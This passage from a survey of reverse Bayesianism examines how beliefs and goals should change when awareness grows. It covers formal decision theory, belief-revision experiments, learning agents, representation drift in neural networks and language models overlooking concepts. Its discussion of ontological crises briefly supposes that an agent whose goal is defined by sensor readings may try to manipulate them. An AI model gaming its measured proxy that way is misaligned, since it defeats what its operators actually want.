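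*Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds the assumption that the outcome one act would have is statistically independent of the outcome any other would have. Someone still has to supply the probability of each new outcome for each act, but the ratio rule then fixes the probability of every state. If spray C works three times in four whatever A and B would do, the old 0.4 divides into 0.3 and 0.1. Independence is plausible for some pairs of acts, such as fracking that may contaminate groundwater and importing liquefied gas that may explode. It fails for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is. It probably fails for sprays too, since a wet spring affects them all.

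Counting can give a probability to a new possibility that has already happened, but not to one that someone has merely mentioned, because it has no count. Schipper applies the ratio rule to a person who encounters a new kind of object. Under De Morgan's rule, the agronomist with 50 reports, 20 of fungus and 15 of aphids, gives these causes probabilities of 20/51 and 15/51. If the next report names a cause she has never seen, the new cause gets 1/52 and the other two become 20/52 and 15/52, so their ratio is still four to three.

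In Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's model, as Chakravarty and colleagues summarise it, growing awareness can leave the decision maker with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and she judges each act by its lowest expected value across the set. Suppose that in the example above only spray A can close the field, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A is then worth between 49 and 63 and B is worth 60, so she chooses B because A's lowest value is below B's. With a single estimate of 0.1 she would have chosen A. The range makes her ignorance explicit, but she must still use judgement to choose its endpoints, as she would to choose a single figure.

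### When the discovery is also evidence

Awareness consistency is reasonable only if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it often does. Suppose a woman sees her partner enter her best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and concludes the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may have been planning a surprise party for her birthday. She had not thought of that, and this new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

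This example does not contradict Karni and Vierø's theorem about new consequences, because the theorem concerns complete states and "They are warm friends" is an event. That event has gained a new state, in which they are warm friends planning a party. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in such a restricted setting, but they object to treating it as a general requirement of rationality, as some philosophers have done.

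Their cinema example is harder to dismiss because it only splits old possibilities. Suppose a filmgoer thinks a film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that its language may be easy or difficult. She already thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Her probability for a thriller therefore rises, although the rule requires it to stay at one half.

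Defenders of the rule can divide this change into two steps. The table gives some invented figures.

| | Easy | Difficult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Comedy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

She first adds the distinction and keeps the old totals, as the rule requires. She then takes the owner into account and raises the probability of an easy film from 0.6 to 0.9. Two thirds of the easy films and a quarter of the difficult ones are thrillers, so the probability of a thriller becomes 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.625. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises reverse Bayesianism in this direction. If a person follows the rule when her awareness grows and also updates in the ordinary way, an observer who measures her beliefs only afterwards sees the combined effect.

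Steele and Stefánsson consider the second step artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps to prompt it. But she already had an opinion about the owner, and the new distinction made that opinion relevant. A machine could carry out the same two steps literally, by adding a variable and then rereading its stored records. However, under this defence, the rule alone constrains her final beliefs very little, because a suitable second step can change the odds between two old possibilities by almost any amount.

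A discovery can also rule out old states. In *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) describe an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without it, he is sure to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of competing next month, and will otherwise compete next year. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive, so if he takes it, he cannot compete next month and might never compete again. The discovery adds "never competes again" to his list of consequences and eliminates the state that made the drug attractive.

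The amended axiom requires consistent choices only over old states that survive, so the ratio rule applies only to those. In the athlete's case, just one old state survives, so there is no ratio to preserve. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø justify the amendment by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support its truth, so it is reasonable to delete falsified states and keep the odds between the rest. This doesn't seem to follow, because ordinary evidence often shifts the odds between hypotheses without falsifying any of them, as it does in the filmgoer's reasoning about the owner.

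A person's reason for pointing out a new possibility can also be evidence. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing all the levels of cost that contractors can have. If she has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs wants to mention them, because otherwise her offers would not cover his expenses. When there are three possible levels and she has overlooked the highest, contractors at the two lower levels also want to mention it, because it makes them look better. With more levels, some lower-cost contractors may prefer to keep quiet, so she can learn something about a contractor's own costs from his decision to speak. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her. Francetich and Schipper therefore apply the ratio rule only to the kinds of contractor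 that she cannot rule out by considering who would want to speak. A farmer who hears about a spray's side effects from a company that sells a rival spray should similarly consider why the company mentioned them.

### Which proportions to keep

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) uses two cases that look formally alike to raise a different problem. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant in his landlord's flat, and hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

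If you keep the odds between every pair of old propositions, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero even though you are now aware of that possibility. The natural response is to lower the probabilities of "the landlord" and "Bob" while keeping them equal, which makes "a tenant" more likely than "the landlord".

In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you also give "a lion lands face up" 0.5. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. This time heads and tails should stay equally likely, and the probability you give to Stonehenge should come only from the lion's 0.5.

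| | Before | Natural revision, if the new possibility gets 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A tenant (Bob or another) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails (lion or Stonehenge) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Steele and Stefánsson proposed limiting the rule to pairs of propositions for which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. Their definition covers pairs in which both propositions are incompatible with the new possibility, and pairs whose odds would stay the same if it were true. The restricted rule gives the right answer for the singer. For the coin, it requires heads and the lion to be equally likely, because both are incompatible with Stonehenge, and so it makes a fair coin more likely to land tails. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can work, because the two cases have the same starting probabilities and logical relations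 but different right answers.

Her explanation is that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If Bob lives in what looks like communal accommodation, another tenant would hardly surprise you. If you have often stayed in his small flat and know both men well, you would be astonished. These dispositions differ before you think of the other tenant, and they help determine how your beliefs should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's cases to show that a theory has to explain how the set of possibilities changes before it can specify how to extend beliefs to the new set. This would help distinguish the two cases, though it leaves much of the explanation to the account of how the set changes.

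The problem is easy to reproduce in a machine. Suppose the controller gives a bad harvest a probability of 0.3, and its model includes only one cause, aphids, so aphids also have a probability of 0.3. An engineer now adds fungus as a second cause. If the 0.3 came from counting bad harvests, it should stay the same, and some of the failures attributed to aphids were presumably due to fungus. If it came from counting aphid outbreaks, the probability of a bad harvest should rise. To choose between these revisions, the controller needs a record of where each probability came from.

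### Beliefs that rested on the old list

There may be no reason to keep the old proportions between probabilities if they depended on how many possibilities were on the list. Pettigrew (2024), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, imagines someone who knows nothing about the politics of her friend Jan and gives equal probabilities to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She doesn't know how common any of the four positions is, so she gives each a probability of a quarter. Liberal is now twice as likely as conservative, though the two were equal before. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable for her to do this, because she would have done the same had she known the four positions from the start.

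One objection is that ordoliberals are a subcategory, and that splitting conservatives into ten factions could, by the same reasoning, make Jan probably a conservative. Pettigrew replies that the usual hierarchy of political labels is little evidence of how common each position is. The example is strongest when the old probabilities were based only on the list of options. If they were based on 50 seasons of harvest records, dividing one category is no reason to change that category's total probability.

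Pettigrew also asks whether the standard arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating still work when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. He considers six arguments, all of which support the same rule for responding to new evidence. When applied to new possibilities, they support three different norms. One places no constraint on the new beliefs, one places modest constraints, and one is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

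Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratio rule but allows for doubt about the old probabilities. Suppose a farmer is 90% confident that a wet and a dry spring are equally likely, and 10% confident that a wet one is twice as likely. She acts on the view she is most confident in, so she treats them as equally likely. Then she becomes aware of a new distinction, such as whether the clover flowers. There are many ways to extend each view to the new states while keeping its ratio. If she spreads her 90% evenly over ten extensions of the first view but considers only one extension of the second, each of the ten gets 9% and the one gets 10%, which makes it the most probable. She therefore switches to treating a wet spring as twice as likely, although every step followed the ratio rule.

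The same thing can happen however small her initial doubt, if she considers enough extensions of the view she favours. Schipper presents this as a generalisation of reverse Bayesianism that may suit discoveries so large that they shake a person's confidence in everything she believed before. But the switch happens only because she acts on the single most probable view. If she averaged over all the views, a wet spring would have a probability of about 0.52 both before and after.

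A weaker requirement concerns what someone expects before the discovery. Under Steele and Stefánsson's principle of awareness reflection, as London and Mohseni (2025) summarise it in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after her awareness grows. The filmgoer may end up with a probability of 0.625 for a thriller, as long as she did not expect to move in that direction. London and Mohseni adopt a similar principle for agents who examine an option more closely. The option may turn out to be more or less probable than it seemed, while the probabilities of the unexamined options keep the same ratios to one another. These principles rule out predictable bias, but they don't establish whether any particular revision was right.

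### How people revise their beliefs

Experiments can test whether people follow the ratio rule, but not whether they should. An earlier version of the study by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, describes two pre-registered experiments in which participants encountered events they could not have foreseen. Participants did not systematically deviate from the rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable, which suggests they had not set any probability aside for it.

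The result depends on how much of the old situation remains. According to Becker and colleagues, people kept the old proportions when the changed world still contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model for a quite different one. This fits the theoretical objections, since the old odds are worth keeping only while the process that produced them continues. The finding about deviations also covers only systematic ones, so individual participants may have departed from the rule in both directions.

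In an earlier experiment, Ma and Schipper (2017) tested the axiom that a discovery leaves attitudes to risk unchanged, and could not reject it. Schipper notes that the participants became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries. They did not have to reconsider what the old outcomes were worth, the way a farmer would if she learned that her good harvests had been killing a neighbour's bees.

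### A learner that enlarges its own model

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that starts without some of the variables and actions it needs and adds them as it learns. In one test, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. It starts with one action, moving, and one variable, whether the owner has coffee. Its model leaves out rain, the umbrella, and the actions for buying and delivering coffee.

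An expert watches and occasionally gives advice of the form "in the last step, it would have been better to do this than that". In the standard setting, the expert waits more than ten steps between pieces of advice, and speaks only if the robot is doing badly enough or has gone more than 50 steps without finishing. Three kinds of event then show the robot that its model is incomplete:

- The advice mentions an action that is not on its list, such as buying coffee. The robot adds the action.
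- Two pieces of advice contradict each other. The expert recommends fetching the umbrella on one occasion and moving on at another, and the robot's variables have the same values both times. It asks which variable differed, and the expert might answer "rain".
- The rewards do not fit. If two situations with the same description bring different rewards, no reward function over the known variables can be right, so the robot asks for a variable that affects the reward and is not yet in its reward function.

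With contradictory advice or rewards, the robot produces a local warning by itself. The name of the missing variable comes from the expert.

After each discovery, the robot carries over its beliefs about which variables influence which. Suppose it gives 80% probability to the hypothesis that only the umbrella affects whether it gets wet, and 20% to the hypothesis that nothing does. When it learns about rain, it moves a fixed share of each hypothesis's probability, 10% in the experiments, to a copy of that hypothesis that adds rain as an influence.

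| What affects getting wet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only | 80% | 72% |
| Nothing | 20% | 18% |
| Umbrella and rain | not considered | 8% |
| Rain only | not considered | 2% |

The old hypotheses keep their ratio of four to one, as in reverse Bayesianism. The theory doesn't specify the share for the new ones, so the designers chose it. The robot also discards its old counts, because it never recorded whether it was raining at the time. It keeps the probabilities it had inferred from those counts, but gives them only as much weight as a few observations, so new experience can soon override them.

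Innes and Lascarides prove that, if every missing variable matters to the best policy, the agent's performance eventually comes within the expert's tolerance of the best possible. In the coffee problem, which has 256 state–action pairs, the robot reached the best policy within runs of 1,000 steps. In a larger problem, which involved shaping, painting and connecting parts in a factory, the agent began with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions and converged on optimal behaviour in runs of 10,000 steps. The factory problem has 55,296 states, not the roughly one million given in the paper, because the paper's own count of 774,144 is of state–action pairs.

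Innes and Lascarides also tested an agent that went back to its initial beliefs after every discovery. It still found the best policy in the coffee problem, but it was slower there and in the factory than the agent that kept its beliefs. Old beliefs are evidently a useful starting point, though the experiment compared keeping them only with discarding them, not with other ways of revising them. The agent could also remain unaware of things that mattered only a little. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never heard that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough.

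The guarantee depends heavily on an expert who knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and shares a formal language with the agent. If a real agronomist recommended spray A one day and spray B on another day that looked the same to the controller, it might be because of the clover or because she had changed her mind. The reward test assumes that the same situation always brings the same reward. Harvests vary by chance, so on the barley farm the test would raise an alarm almost every season. It would never detect the bees' deaths, because they cost the farm nothing.

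The agent must also be able to observe a new variable after learning that it exists. A controller whose camera cannot pick out clover could learn the word from the agronomist and still be unable to tell on which days to use spray B. The agent must still recognise its old variables after the change too, which is not guaranteed when engineers retrain a neural network.

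## Which assumptions of the formal models fail for learned representations

The coffee robot could keep its old beliefs when it learned about rain because its variables were stored in a list, and "umbrella" kept its meaning when the list grew, but a neural network has no such list. Formal models of unawareness mostly assume that someone can write down the states, that an agent either is or is not aware of an event, and that old events and old preferences survive when the state space grows. All four assumptions fail to some degree in trained networks, and the known fixes are only partial.

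### A list of states

An engineer wrote down the four states of the sprayer's controller, and the lattice of state spaces also starts from spaces that a modeller has already listed. A trained network comes with no such list, so someone has to find out which situations it treats alike. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used planetary orbits to test whether a network that predicts well has learned the states a scientist would use.

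A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each presented as a sequence of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

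Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law for every sample when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true state as input.

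The contrast with the comparison model is good evidence that the network had not organised orbits by their Newtonian states. The network probably did not contain five separate laws of gravity, because the search would also return a different odd formula for each sample if the network's answers followed no simple law.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test and applied it to the board game Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a small set of labelled games, and examined the labels it gave to other games. A network that works from the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Over many such tasks, it should also give different boards different labels reasonably often. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

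| | Treats the same board alike | Tells different boards apart |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained to predict Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict moves made the transformer and the four other types of network worse at telling boards apart, although the transformer's top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. All five were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Similarly, the sprayer's controller treats fields with and without clover as the same because clover does not affect the harvest it has to predict.

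*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were initially no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of position from these codes explained only 86% of the variance, which is too imprecise for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to correct small errors. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it could use. The table shows how well a linear readout could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect.

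| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network calculated forces, as Newton did, when given two positions, and fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when given 100. For a given sun, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, together with the planet's position and direction of travel on it, determines its velocity. A formal model would therefore count these as two descriptions of the same states. The difference matters for a network because later steps can use some quantities more easily than others.

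This repair depends on already knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's law needs only two. The network with 100 positions predicted better, so an engineer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that one. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a readout can find only what someone has thought to look for. Someone would have to think of bees before using a readout to discover that a controller's model leaves them out.

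A network may also fail to use the states a readout finds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared the true position in a board game with the position recovered by a readout and with the moves the model treated as possible. When training combined move prediction with the readout's objective, the readout always agreed with the true position, but the model's moves agreed with it much less.

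### Awareness that is all or nothing

Holliday defines awareness as being able to apply a distinction from any starting point, and assumes that agents reason perfectly about whatever they are aware of. A network may be able to apply a distinction in some situations but not in others.

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks usually assume that a feature, such as the presence of clover, corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the activity for an input x as

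a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the input, and φᵢ is the vector the layer uses to encode that feature. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if their vectors are not all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, and it works well when few features occur together.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer encodes clover, wet soil and aphids as three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Any one feature produces its own arrow, and any two produce an arrow halfway between theirs. All three together cancel out, so a wet field with clover and aphids has the same encoding as a field with none of them. In the other six of the eight possible combinations, the network can detect whether clover is present, even though it is not aware of clover in Holliday's sense.

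A feature can also be weak. Masip and colleagues measure how cleanly a layer encodes feature i by its allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Suppose the arrow for clover is at 60 degrees to the arrow for barley, which has length 1, and there are no other features.

| Length of the clover arrow | Capacity for clover |
|---|---|
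| 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |

With only two arrows in a plane, a well-chosen readout could still separate them exactly, but a little noise would obscure the short one. The capacity falls smoothly as the arrow shrinks, so any cutoff above zero for calling the network unaware of clover is arbitrary.

An engineer could try to restore a yes-or-no notion of awareness by extracting a list of features and setting a threshold for each. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity as a weighted sum of vectors from a dictionary much larger than the layer. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activity accurately while using few vectors at a time.

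The dictionary never reconstructs the activity exactly, and some researchers call the remainder "dark matter". *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) measures the share of the activity's variance that the dictionary explains, and how much worse a language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activity. It also tests whether a linear formula can predict the remainder from the activity. If it can, the remainder probably contains ordinary features that the dictionary did not learn.

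It is risky to infer that a system is unaware of something because the dictionary has no entry for it. A dictionary could explain 95% of the variance in the system's activity and still omit clover, because a feature can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the activity. Masip and colleagues add that training the same kind of autoencoder twice can produce different features, and that an autoencoder can split one concept into several features or absorb it into another. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to need more than one direction.

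### Old events that keep their identity

The ratio rule compares the probability of a state before and after a discovery, so the state has to be the same one both times. Even formal models without the rule assume this. In Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), an agent who suspects she is missing something has placeholder propositions in her model, and when she makes a discovery she can replace a placeholder with the new proposition. Her odds between old propositions may change, since she learns something about how much she had missed, but the old propositions keep their meaning.

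A network's outputs can meet this condition. Networks usually turn a score z for each output into a probability proportional to exp(z), so the odds of a good harvest against a bad one are exp(z_good − z_bad). Adding a third output for a closed field does not change that difference. If the controller gives a good harvest 90% and a bad one 10%, and the new output takes 20%, the old ones fall to 72% and 8%, which is still nine to one. The ratio rule therefore holds automatically as long as nothing else changes.

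Something else usually does change, because engineers have to train the new output, and training normally alters layers that all the outputs share. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact formula for the effect when the last layer stays fixed. If an input's representation moves by e, the difference between the scores of outputs y and c changes by

(u_y − u_c) · e,

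where u_y and u_c are the weights that the last layer uses for those outputs. A change of about 0.7 doubles the odds, from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. The ratio rule therefore holds only if the representation does not move at all or moves at right angles to u_y − u_c. Some of the movement may be a proper response to evidence in the new training data, but the network keeps no separate record of which part that is.

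Wu measured such movement in a 48-layer language model that learned seven tasks in a row. The table shows how far its representations of general mathematics and code problems moved, relative to their original size. An adapter is a small set of extra weights.

| What the training changed | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on every task | 97% | 39% |
| A new adapter for each task, merged into the model | 64% | 35% |
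| Only a separate memory table | 26% | 15% |

Turning a vector by 58 degrees without changing its length, or nearly doubling its length, would give a figure of 97%. These figures do not measure lost knowledge. How much the model forgot about an earlier task depended on how far the representations of that task's own inputs moved, not on how far those of general inputs moved.

With the memory table, the general representations were about as far from their original positions after the seventh task as after the first. They still moved with each task, but the later movements largely cancelled out. With either kind of adapter, the distance kept growing. Wu recommends storing new knowledge only in the table. An input that uses none of the rewritten rows keeps the same representation, so for such inputs the old events do keep their identity. However, the model with the table learned new tasks less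 well, and tasks stored in the table interfered with one another. By one measure, it forgot as much about old tasks as the model with a single adapter did.

A network's outputs can also change long before its representations do. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained networks on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then continued training on text that used only three of them. The other three quickly fell from half of the expansions the networks produced to almost none, but the networks continued to interpret them correctly in text for orders of magnitude more training steps. A network trained on English and French, and then only on English, stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, while its representation of French deteriorated only later.

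In the period between, the network gives French a probability close to zero but still represents it. An engineer who looked only at the outputs could not tell this state from the later one, in which the representation has deteriorated. Retraining the network on French would reveal the difference, because it recovered French immediately if retrained before the deterioration and much less well if retrained afterwards.

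Luo and colleagues attribute the slower loss, the decay of the representations, to random variation in the training updates, which gradually moves the weights. Cutting the learning rate to a third made the networks take roughly three times as long to stop using the removed expansions, but their representations took about nine times as long to decay. We would expect this if a steady push caused the first change and accumulated noise caused the second. Penalising movement away from the original weights delayed or prevented the decay.

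In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a series of tasks in a simulated world whose features were all known. The network most easily lost features that were both weak and heavily overlapped with others, even though training kept returning to some old examples. Strong features tended to survive despite overlap. If this holds in larger networks, a distinction like clover is at particular risk, because training on harvest forecasts does not strengthen it.

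Masip and colleagues distinguish two ways that retraining can damage a feature. It can rotate the vector that represents the feature, so that later steps no longer decode it correctly although the information is still there, or it can shorten the vector until the feature fades. They trained an image classifier on ten classes, two at a time, then rebuilt its last step to match the vectors' new positions. If the vectors had only rotated, this would have restored the lost accuracy. It did so for the first pair of classes but barely helped with the others, so fading was probably the main cause. The experiment was small, and a variant in which the network had to choose among all the classes showed more overlap.

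Researchers have followed features through training with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several versions of a network but gives each version its own direction for each feature. The shared dictionary lets engineers match feature 12 in the new network to feature 12 in the old one. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) used a crosscoder on language models and found signs that further training gradually suppresses or removes features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders use their limited slots for shared features and seldom pick up those specific to the retrained model. A newly added distinction is therefore easy to miss. The paper's remedy is to reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models.

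Even a perfect match would not be enough for the ratio rule, because the rule needs probabilities and a crosscoder supplies only directions and strengths. The controller outputs a probability of a bad harvest, but the strength of a feature that responds to wet soil is not the probability that the soil is wet. To get that probability, an engineer would have to train a separate readout both before and after the retraining, and a change in the odds could then come from either the network or the readout.

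### Preferences that carry over

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not change how someone ranks gambles over the old consequences. An artificial agent may have a more basic problem if its goal refers to things that its new model does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model without clearly defined atoms replaces the old one, the goal no longer has a definite meaning.

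De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into old ones and then apply the old goal. If φ(o|s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, the value of s is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U_old(o).

A program searches for a pair of translations, φ and one in the opposite direction, that let each model approximate the other's predictions. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

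In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program found this translation:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
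| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to cell 5, the new right end, which seems correct. If its goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, it would now give the new cell 2 a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only when the models have a finite number of states and the sensors and actions stay the same, and the calculation is impractical for large models. Even in the corridor example, the search found several different solutions, and the one above is the best of ten runs.

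The formula also has a limit that faster computers would not remove. It always values a new state at an average of old values, because the values of φ are probabilities. Suppose the controller assigns 100 to a good harvest and 0 to a bad one, and an engineer adds the bees to its model. "Good harvest, bees dead" and "good harvest, bees alive" are both worth 100 because both correspond to "good harvest". A closed field would get some value between 0 and 100, although the farmer may think it worse than any bad harvest. The translation preserves the old goal, which assigns no value to bees. Karni and Vierø's value for an unknown consequence can lie outside the old range, but someone has to supply it.

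Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the translation, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what people want, and an agent may try to manipulate them. For the controller, the reading would be the harvest figure, which doesn't measure anything about bees.

Researchers cannot apply De Blanc's method directly to a neural network without a list of its states, but they can sometimes transfer a single direction from one network to another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. Its method finds the shared dictionary features closest to the vector in one model and builds a similar vector for another model from them. This could help move a goal into a retrained network, but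 only the parts of the goal that both networks represent.

### Models that add explicit components

Some systems come closer to meeting the formal models' assumptions because they build their states from explicit components and add a new component when the data fit none of the existing ones. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a system that learns simple video games this way, without a neural network. The system divides each frame into objects with a position, a colour and a shape, sorts the objects into types, and represents their movement with a growing collection of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.

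For each new observation y, AXIOM calculates how well every existing component explains it, as an average log probability density. It adds a component if the best score is below

log p₀(y) + log α.

Here p₀(y) is the density that an empty component would give the observation, and α controls how readily the model adds components. If p₀(y) is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the threshold corresponds to a density of 0.001. If the best existing component gives an observation a density of only 0.0005, the model starts a new component. This avoids the problem of a test that never triggers, because the observation only has to be improbable, not impossible, but the designers still have to choose α.

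When AXIOM adds a component, the existing ones don't change. The new component gets its own count, so the old ones keep their relative weights, as the ratio rule requires. But every 500 frames, AXIOM also tries to simplify its model by merging some of the components that describe how objects interact. It judges each merger by its effect on predictions of rewards and movements, so two situations that have the same rewards and movements can end up as one, much as the controller's fields did.

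The system learned quickly. After 10,000 steps in each of ten games, on average it scored higher than two neural-network agents in six games, level with the better one in two, and lower than both in two. It used 0.3 million to 1.6 million parameters, while the networks used about 6 million and 420 million.

Halfway through one game, the experimenters changed the colour of every object. AXIOM classified the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dropped slightly before recovering. Changing the objects' shapes did not cause this problem. When the experimenters told the system in advance that colours might change, it could identify the objects by shape and keep what it had learned. So the growth rule alone could not distinguish a new kind of object from an old one whose colour had changed.

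AXIOM's explicit components depend on assumptions that its designers built in, and the designers name this as the system's main limitation. They decided that the world consists of objects and chose which properties an object can have. They tested the system on games with simple, single-coloured shapes. Each collection of components also has a maximum size. AXIOM can add a new type of object but not a new property. On the barley farm, it might add a type for hives once the camera showed one, but it could not represent pesticide in the honey, because the pesticide does not change a hive's position, colour or shape.

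## Whether language models can report what they have left out

Unlike AXIOM, a language model can represent pesticide in honey, because people have written about it. Language models are trained on a large share of everything people have published, and most can explain, when asked, how an insecticide reaches bees through flowering clover. Strict unawareness should therefore be rare in them, though a model may still write a plan that leaves out bees.

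### Available concepts and used concepts

Suppose the farmer replaces the sprayer's controller with a language model. She gives it her field notes, which mention that the clover is in flower, and asks it to plan Thursday's spraying. The model picks spray A and specifies the dose, the highest safe wind speed and how to rinse the tank. When she asks whether bees matter here, it answers that spray A will kill them and switches to spray B. Her question gave it no new evidence, so by the test used earlier for people, the omission was inattention rather than unawareness.

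A concept is available to a model if the model can apply it when asked. A plan uses the concept if changing the relevant fact would have changed the plan. Here, that means choosing B when the clover is in flower and A when it is not. Even if the plan mentions bees, the choice may have depended only on the harvest.

Language models can easily fail to use a simple concept. In a question that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

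They then varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with public parameters, and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. If the need for the car determined the car-wash answers, distance would not affect them. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only shifted it by a roughly constant amount. At 100 metres, six models still preferred to walk to the car wash. The seventh preferred to drive, mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

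The surrounding text also affects whether a model uses what it has learned. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a short set of reasoning instructions, it mentioned in all 20 trials that the car had to be at the car wash. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it did so in seven of 20 trials with one prompt and in none with another.

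### When a warning carries information

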